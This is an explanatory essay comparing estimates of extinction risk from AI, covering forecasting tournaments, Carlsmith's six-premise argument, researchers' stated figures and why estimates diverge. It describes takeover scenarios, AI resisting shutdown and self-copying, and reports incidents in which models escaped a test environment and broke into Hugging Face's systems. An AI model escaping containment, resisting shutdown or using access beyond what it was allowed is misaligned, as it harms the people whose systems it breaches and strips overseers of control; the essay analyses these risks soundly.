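People who follow AI closely have done better on this kind of question. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts for 2025 that 421 people, most with some experience in AI, had made in an online survey. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

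Their median forecasts for two of five AI benchmarks were almost exactly right. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. They slightly overestimated progress on one programming test and underestimated progress on computer use and on cybersecurity, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating to "high" for its models' potential to help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons, but it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

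This group's success with benchmarks does not show that their fears are justified. Those who expected the most capable machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, the institute likewise found no link between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the risk by 2100.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might eventually forecast better than people. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he had changed his mind. An AI system built by a company he works with had come third in the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. On 20 August an AI system was leading the summer cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

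In July, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election.

This makes the four models' 12.3% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe more credible than it would have been a year ago. But Alexander points out that nobody yet knows how far the skill carries over to other kinds of forecast, such as conditional ones. These estimate how one event would change the chances of another. LEAP's questions about slow and rapid progress call for conditional forecasts, and any forecast of what AI would do if it became able to take control is also conditional.

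### From the next two years to the next century

Superforecasters earned their name on questions that mostly resolved within about two years. On such questions they can look up how often similar events have happened, and they soon find out when they are wrong. When they forecast human extinction from AI, they have no known cases of a species building machines more intelligent than itself, and they will get no useful feedback before the end of the century.

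Humanity's survival to 2100 would be almost no evidence of whether the superforecasters or the AI experts were right, because both groups expect it. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding AI extinction until then, and the AI experts gave it 97%. If humanity survives, someone who now thinks the two groups equally likely to be right should give the superforecasters a probability of 0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97), or 50.7%. The difference between the forecasts would be obvious with a thousand similar planets, because AI would kill everyone on about 30 of them if the experts were right and on about four if the superforecasters were.

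Some commenters on the tournament also doubted that good forecasters as a class give low estimates. One noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, and Metaculus both put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. This is a very small sample, and the commenter admitted to having higher estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares two groups chosen for their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

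In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt et al. (2026) see the same difficulty in forecasts of AGI, too few of which have been settled to show whose methods work. Some disagreements disappear when people agree on a definition, but colleagues with similar training who look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions about the risks.

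However, parts of the argument can be tested in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions will have answers. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Another concerns labour force participation in rich countries. The answers will show who better understood the speed of AI progress and its effect on work, which are both relevant to whether extinction or mass unemployment would come first.

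They will provide less evidence about whether AI would kill people. Suppose both groups from 2022 now accepted LEAP's dates, which imply roughly a 60% chance of AGI by 2065, but kept their earlier estimates of the extinction risk if AGI arrives, which were about 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the AI experts. Ignoring extinction without AGI, their estimates for 2100 would be about 0.6% and 3.6%. The experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters', even if the superforecasters accepted that they had badly misjudged the speed of AI progress. These figures are rough because the two surveys defined AGI differently.

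## Estimates by named researchers and the reasoning behind them

Most people who give a p(doom) never show how they reached it. Joseph Carlsmith showed his reasoning in April 2021, when he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the argument for the risk into six premises and gives each one a probability, so readers who reject his conclusion can see which premise they disagree with.

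### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimated the chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He left out other dangers, such as people misusing AI. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands what power would let it do, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or strategy: 65%.
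2. People have strong incentives to build such AI: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would, but that still look attractive enough to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good: 40%.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

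The chance that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%.

Carlsmith found the premise about alignment hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build AI that would never seek power in any situation. But developers only need it to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and they can limit its abilities, monitor it and test it first. He was also far from sure that $1 trillion of damage would lead to a complete loss of control, since that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

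Because the probabilities multiply, modest changes to each have a large effect on the result. Halving all six gives 0.08%, and setting them all to 90% gives 53%. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. The first two have become much easier to accept since then. AI can now solve famous mathematical problems and break into computer systems, and companies are competing to build stronger versions. Treating both premises as certain and leaving the other four unchanged gives just under 10%. Faster AI progress alone could therefore no more than double the original estimate. A higher figure would require greater pessimism about alignment, or about how people would respond when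 AI went wrong.

### What reviewers and superforecasters made of it

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review the report, and Carlsmith (2021) collected their comments in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Twelve reviewers eventually gave overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%.

The lowest estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad. He wanted a better argument that AI would seek power as a means to other goals, and doubted that humans would lose power permanently. The highest came from Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has warned about misaligned AI for many years.

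The forecasting company Good Judgment also asked a group of superforecasters about the six premises. Carlsmith (2023) reports their final medians from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 100% | 20% |
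| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 90% | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 30% |
| Humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% | 98% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 69% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | At least 77% | 0.00002% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises gives a 42% chance that powerful AI is possible, attractive to build and hard to align, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But their estimate of the chance that such AI would lead to an existential catastrophe was about 50 times lower than his. They expected people to limit the damage, and many didn't regard a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself.

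Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much to trust their forecasts of distant events. He also considered the last premise mostly an ethical question, which a good forecasting record doesn't especially qualify someone to answer.

### Whether long chains give low answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that people who break an event into many stages tend to underestimate its probability. His essay *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which implies less than 2% overall. Once Trump was through four of them, the same method implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

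Silver multiplied correctly, but according to Yudkowsky he used probabilities that did not account for the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and so has a better chance of surviving the fifth.

The same could be true of AI. Suppose the world is equally likely to be good or bad at handling dangerous technology. If it is bad at it, each of six premises has an 80% chance of being true, and if it is good at it, each has a 20% chance. Any one premise, taken alone, has a 50% chance. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6%, but the real chance that all six are true is

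½ × 0.8⁶ + ½ × 0.2⁶ ≈ 13%

Someone who learned that the first premise was true should suspect that the world was bad at this, and so raise the probability of the second premise to 68%, the third to 76% and the last few to almost 80%. Most people find it hard to raise their estimates this much for something they are only imagining.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) suspects that Carlsmith's answer depends mostly on the number of steps in his argument. People who want to seem reasonable put each step near 50%, so six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares also points out that the same method can be used to estimate the chance of survival instead. For example, if humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously, then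 giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% makes the chance of survival only 22.5%.

Carlsmith replied that multiplying probabilities is right when an event really does require many things to happen, such as a shark eating someone while lightning strikes them, just after they win the lottery. He thinks an AI catastrophe has at least three separate requirements: someone has to build the AI, alignment has to be difficult, and people have to fail to deal with it. He considers Soares's conditions for survival less strictly necessary, because humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

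Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence against the objection, because he deliberately kept his answers consistent.

Other people's answers suggest that the bias is real. The superforecasters gave 1% when they estimated the catastrophe directly, five times the product of their medians. Soares got 69% from six steps and 77% from three. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers to the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' gap may come partly from multiplying medians from different people, and a direct guess isn't always more accurate than multiplying a chain of estimates. But multiplying Thorstad's estimate by five to correct for the bias would only raise it to 0.0001%, so the method can't account for most of the disagreement.

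### Why Soares and Yudkowsky expect the worst

Soares estimated an 85% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2070, and thought that if it did, humanity had about a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe. His main hope was that AI would take longer than he expected.

He thinks intelligence is the main thing an AI would need to kill everyone. His example is an AI that designs microscopic machines, hires people over the internet to do the laboratory work, and lets the machines spread into everyone's blood before they kill. A design that is 90% right might be useless, so a small improvement could make a harmless AI deadly. Carlsmith doubts that abilities usually appear so suddenly, and gives the example of the first planes, which flew only a few hundred feet before later ones gradually went further. Carlsmith also finds it harder to describe a convincing takeover that doesn't involve advanced biotechnology,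 microscopic machines of this kind or nearly unlimited hacking.

Soares thinks humanity could fail at alignment even if it is not extraordinarily hard. Researchers would have to solve it after someone first builds a dangerous system and before anyone releases one. He compares expecting this to go smoothly to expecting new software to have no bugs. He adds that evolution selected humans for having children, yet humans invented condoms. Carlsmith replies that developers, unlike evolution, can look for unwanted goals and train against them. He also expects developers to have years of experience with weaker systems.

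They also disagree about whether a smaller disaster would make people act. Soares points to Covid, which cost around $10 trillion without leading governments to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith points to the reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He thinks an AI that killed 50 million people would lead to bans on research and even threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares accepts that this might happen, but thinks an AI able to kill 50 million people would probably be able to kill everyone.

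This disagreement had a small test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated this and similar incidents. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a much more powerful model. That is closer to what Soares predicted, although the damage was tiny compared with the disasters he and Carlsmith had in mind.

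Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on a problem with training AI to accept correction. Staying switched on helps an AI achieve almost any goal. Developers can train it to accept being switched off, but only while it is too weak to resist. Yudkowsky doubts this training would still work once the AI was much more intelligent and able to resist successfully. A reader of Soares's comments found this plausible but saw no decisive argument for it, and doubted that anyone could be 95% sure about systems nobody yet knew how to build.

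In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. They want governments to stop anyone from doing so.

### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 started a public argument about extinction, gave no probability for it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes his prediction that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

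Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, wrote that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered the risks from current systems low.

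Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad in the next few years. He said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Hubinger did not explain how he reached 10%. The lack of a plan for alignment is a reason to worry, but his figure also depends on whether superintelligence arrives within ten years and whether it would kill everyone. A figure above 10% doesn't require an extreme opinion on any of these questions. Someone who gave a 50% chance each to superintelligence arriving, being misaligned, and killing everyone would get 12.5%.

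Hubinger may know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. But people who fear AI are also more likely to take jobs like his. Carlsmith, for example, had already put the risk above 10% when he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining the company to help design the character of its AI, Claude.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His statement is more surprising because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, and had told Kokotajlo that AI would probably speed up the economy before humans reached the point of no return.

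Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave no number either. He expects humans to lose control permanently if someone builds superintelligence without better alignment, and Axios quotes him as adding that "most people could die". Neither statement is a forecast of extinction. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives an older estimate of his, a 22% chance of AI takeover, and notes that he distinguished this from the chance of extinction. This figure is second-hand and, given his latest statement, may be out of date.

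### Hinton, Bengio and Amodei

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". He has previously put the risk at 10–20%. He also told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

Hinton often argues that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. Carlsmith discusses a similar argument, that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He finds it suggestive but incomplete. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so intelligence isn't always enough. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people can shape the AI they build. The comparison is a reason for caution, but no one can calculate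 a probability of extinction from it.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, gave a rough calculation in an interview with Australia's ABC in July 2023. He put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 50%. If it arrived, he thought that AI, or people using it, would more likely than not act against humanity on a large scale, and he gave humanity about a 50% chance of defending itself. From these steps he estimated about a 20% chance of catastrophe, which implies a probability of about 80% for the second step.

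Bengio's estimate is now old and, unlike Carlsmith's, includes deliberate misuse of AI. It concerns future systems; the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, which Bengio chaired, concluded that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control.

Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In 2023 he had put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, and he too included misuse by people and governments. He gave no deadline. He nevertheless runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology. According to Nolan, Coxon says Anthropic's staff reason that no rival will act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of making superintelligence safe. If others would build it anyway, this argument might justify building it at almost any level of risk, so it can't be used to estimate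 that risk.

### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also calls any p(doom) a wild guess. He gives no percentage, but he considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people wrongly assume an intelligent machine would want to dominate. They reasoned that humans want power and fear death because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that AI has no such history.

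This is a good reply to anyone who imagines an AI with human ambitions, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such ambitions, because an AI could seek power as a means to almost any other goal. The disagreement is about whether developers will build AI that pursues goals persistently enough to do this, and whether they could reliably set limits on it.

Sergiu Klainerman calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He doubts that AI can keep improving itself without new ideas from people. He argues that human intelligence also depends on judgement, imagination and the experience of having a body, which AI lacks even when it solves famous problems.

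Klainerman's argument is strongest against short timelines. If he is right, a takeoff within a few years is unlikely, and so is the near-term danger that worries Christiano. But Carlsmith's premises don't mention recursive self-improvement, and they allow 50 years for people to supply the new ideas. An AI also wouldn't need to feel hunger or invent calculus to hack a power station.

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the public has misunderstood what the Anthropic researchers fear. He explains in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly gets its next action from a language model and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. He thinks the danger comes from a small class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools, place under few restrictions and leave unsupervised for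 days. He doubts these agents could become superintelligent but thinks they could do enormous harm. He believes companies could stop building them and lose almost no revenue.

Newport's explanation fits the July incidents better than it fits Hubinger's forecast, which covers the next ten years of AI. His claim about revenue conflicts with Carlsmith's premise that people have strong incentives to build dangerous AI. But the companies are building these agents anyway, and Newport suspects their motive is an almost religious belief in superintelligence. That motive would satisfy Carlsmith's premise as well as profit would.

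Security experts mostly want to deal with the incidents that have already happened. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who calls these incidents security failures and thinks better security is a more attainable place to start than alignment. Dinaburg declines to predict the future. Anthropic at first blamed its own incidents mainly on badly configured tests, but after finding another incident it also blamed its models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Better security would help whether the tests or the models were at fault, at least until an AI became better at attack than people were at defence.

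Jake Gold, a software engineer, objects to giving any number. He argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that when the public hears "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one.

Gold is right that Hubinger's 10% is nothing like an engineer's estimate of how often a bridge will fail, but describing the risk in words can be just as misleading. Carlsmith gave probabilities because one reader could take "significant risk" to mean 1% and another 50%, which makes it hard for them to find out where they disagree. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

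### Why lists of p(doom) mislead

News articles often list p(doom) figures side by side, even though the people who gave them were answering different questions. The table shows what each person in this section was estimating.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | April 2021 | 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| Carlsmith | May 2022 | More than 10% | The same | 2070 |
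| Thorstad | 2021 | 0.00002% | The same | 2070 |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | 65% | The same | 2070 |
| Soares | 2021 | At least 77% | The same | 2070 |
| Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | Catastrophe, including from misuse | About a decade |
| Christiano | Older, second-hand | 22% | AI takeover | Not given |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 2036 |
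| Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Extinction | Not given |
| Christiano | September 2026 | No number | Permanent loss of control, if superintelligence comes without better alignment | "Very near term" |
| Klainerman | October 2026 | No number | AI soon kills everyone | Not given |
| Elon Musk | Undated, second-hand | 20% | Unclear | Not given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Undated, second-hand | 99.99% | Unclear | Not given |
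| LeCun | Undated, second-hand | Less likely than nuclear holocaust | Unclear | Not given |

Hubinger and Carlsmith both said "more than 10%", but Hubinger was estimating the risk of extinction within ten years, and Carlsmith the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment within 48. If the risk were the same every year, 10% would work out to about 1% a year for Hubinger and about 0.2% for Carlsmith. Hubinger's estimate would then be almost five times as high, even though it covers fewer outcomes. The risk probably isn't the same every year, since it depends on when superintelligence arrives, but listing the estimates without their deadlines makes the two men seem to agree.

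Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the 10% median answer to the loss-of-control question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, but that question covered disempowerment as well as extinction and had no deadline.

Journalists can change what an estimate refers to when they repeat it. Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* presents it as a chance that AI "could threaten job losses and security risks". If Amodei's phrase could include mass unemployment, readers can't use his estimate to work out whether extinction would come first.

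The dates of these estimates matter because people change their minds. Carlsmith, for example, had at least doubled his 5% estimate 13 months later. The estimates from 2021 also predate ChatGPT, and the researchers who gave them might answer very differently now.

Lists also favour people who make striking claims. The full title of Zeteo's article refers to nine experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon", so it excluded experts who disagreed. In Axios' list, only Yampolskiy, Musk, Amodei and Hinton have percentages. Using the middle of each range, their average is 38%, or 17.5% without Yampolskiy. Carlsmith's reviewers, who had to read a long report and defend their answers, had a median of just under 3%. Journalists rarely quote estimates as low as the 0.00002% that one philosopher gave. Sceptics who refuse to guess, as Klainerman does, don't affect the average.

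## Why the estimates differ so much

When one person puts p(doom) at 5% and another puts it at 50%, the gap usually comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from answering different questions. We can roughly estimate how much each contributes, because some researchers have varied the question put to the same people, and others have compared answers to a single question among people who disagree.

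Forecasters disagree widely even when they answer the same question. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters all estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, during the same months and in the same format. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

The size of the gap also depends on whether we measure it in percentage points or as a ratio. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, gives an example in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). AI experts began the tournament at 6% for AI extinction by 2100 and ended at 3%, while superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to about 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about eight. Percentage points matter more to someone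 who wants to know whether humanity will probably survive. Ratios matter more for comparing small risks, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and a 0.001% chance amounts to 80,000.

### Different questions

The choice of event to forecast makes a moderate difference to the estimates. AI experts in the tournament thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was four times as likely as AI extinction. The organisers defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000, which would require 99.99994% of people to die. The experts might have given an even lower figure for extinction if they had pictured exactly that. A reader of Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the tournament's future, suspects that many forecasters were imagining a loss of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000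 and 80 million people alive.

People who count permanent disempowerment also have to decide how bad it would be. Carlsmith was 95% sure it would be an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters who reviewed his premises gave a median of 40%. Putting their figure into his calculation cuts his risk estimate from 5% to about 2% without changing any prediction about what AI will do.

A short deadline lowers an estimate much more than a distant one does. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 3,800 times their median for 2030, although the period was only about ten times as long, so they expected nearly all of the risk to come after 2030. A 100-year deadline made much less difference in AI Impacts' survey, where the mean estimate was 14.4% with the deadline and 16.2% without one.

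Some questions also tell people to assume something, such as that AGI will arrive. If AI can cause extinction only once AGI exists, then

P(extinction, assuming AGI) = P(extinction) / P(AGI)

Assuming that AGI arrives should raise a 1% estimate of extinction risk to 5% for someone who gives AGI a 20% chance, but only to 1.25% for someone who gives it an 80% chance. The assumption therefore has a large effect only on people who doubt that AGI is coming. In the tournament's follow-up survey, it raised the superforecasters' median more than fourfold and the AI experts' threefold. It would probably have less effect today, because forecasters have become more confident that AGI will arrive.

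### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of wording comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the tournament. The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results. They first answered in percentages, giving a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

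The institute then surveyed the same group again with a different form. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "1 in X".

| Median answer | As a percentage | As odds, with examples | How many times lower |
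|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so these results can't show which mattered more. A later test suggests that the examples had a strong effect. When the institute removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number left on the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low.

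Percentages can mislead people in the other direction. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction, but put the chance at maybe 15% when the journalist asked if she meant there was none.

The odds answer of 1 in 15 million is hard to take literally. If that were humanity's chance of dying out every 78 years, it could expect to last more than a billion years. Mammal species typically last around a million years. Humans are more adaptable than most mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons. This comparison is a good reason to reject 1 in 15 million as an estimate of the risk of extinction from all causes. It doesn't support an estimate of 5%, because most of that risk would have to come from new technology, and we can learn little about that from the history of other species.

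The percentages may also be too high. Morris explains that people usually treat a very small probability as zero but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it, as a survey about extinction does. So neither format is very reliable when respondents have not thought about the subject before.

The risk from AI relative to the risk from all causes varied less with the answer format than the estimates themselves did. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. Dividing medians is a rough method, but the result suggests that people can compare AI with other threats even when they have little idea how large any of them is.

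Researchers could find a better question format by testing several on risks whose size they already know. Karger tried this during the interview by asking Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, but raised the estimate after hearing the figure for lightning, thinking that deaths from stings were probably somewhat more common. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a larger experiment of this kind in 2024, and the first few hundred responses suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers.

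The institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters, but both groups had also seen example figures. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people to work out why they disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had given very low estimates in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community.

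Over eight weeks in April and May, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups' views hardly changed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard didn't cause the change. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap. Karger doubts that 1,000 hours of discussion would have led them to agree.

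The institute had also hoped to find cruxes, which in this study meant questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. Participants considered about 40 questions, most of which would have answers by 2030. For each one, they estimated the probability of the event and how high the risk would be if it happened and if it didn't.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this only about a 1% chance, but said that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by probability. If *x* is the sceptics' estimate should no such finding appear by 2030, then

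0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x*

which makes *x* about 0.09%. The sceptics were therefore 99% sure that the answer would leave them almost exactly where they started. Even if they were wrong about that and raised their estimate tenfold, they would still be about 19 percentage points below the concerned group.

The results for other cruxes were similar. One of the best cruxes would be expected to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants, or roughly 5%. Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but participants considered them only one at a time. People may also be bad at predicting how they would react. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of real-world demonstration the sceptics had said they would take seriously, although it did not show that the models could also copy themselves and resist being switched off. Asking the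 same people again would be useful.

Each group said it would be strongly influenced if people like themselves changed their views. The concerned group would be influenced if alignment researchers changed their minds, and the sceptics if the tournament's superforecasters came to put the risk of human extinction from AI at 5% or more. Both groups gave much less weight to a change of mind on the other side. The disagreement therefore seems to be partly about whom to trust.

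The sceptics also wanted to know whether a technology capable of killing everyone was likely to exist by 2100, and whether AI would deliberately swing a democratic election. The concerned group gave more weight to progress in alignment and to the possibility of a war between major powers. Karger thinks they expected such a war to speed up investment in AI. The near-term economic effects of AI did not seem likely to change either group's view much, so a sharp rise in unemployment before 2030 would probably do little to settle their argument about extinction.

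### The next thousand years

The two groups agreed about much more when asked about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics put the chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

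Part of this agreement arises because the thousand-year question covered a wider range of outcomes. It included extinction, but also a major fall in population and very low human wellbeing, so the 30% is not an estimate of extinction risk. The longer period can explain the rest only if the sceptics expected the danger to grow. If their 30% came from a constant yearly risk, the chance of such harm before 2100 would be about 2.7%. Their estimate of an existential catastrophe by then was less than a twentieth of that. They must have thought that most of the danger would come later, that most of the possible harms would fall short of an existential catastrophe, or both.

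Other answers suggest that much of the disagreement was about timing. The institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a coordinated decision, while the concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

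The sceptics were not especially optimistic about AI in general. If powerful AI came into use and humanity survived, they were less confident than the concerned group that people would be living well in 2100. Many also considered their own low estimates of the risk worryingly high.

### Base rates and the burden of proof

The two groups began from different facts about the past. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, which they thought made rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents.

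Both are appeals to a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, but it is hard to decide what counts as similar. If AI is one more technology, the record is reassuring, because none of the thousands before it has wiped out humanity. If it is more like a new intelligent species, the record is much worse, but there is also much less evidence than there seems to be. Many species of mammal died out, but humans were the species involved each time, so these extinctions are closer to one precedent than to dozens.

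The sceptics' base rate is a better guide to the next few years than to the end of the century. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at almost all cognitive work by 2100, and nothing like that has happened before. Slow change in the past is still a reason to doubt that the changes will all come at once.

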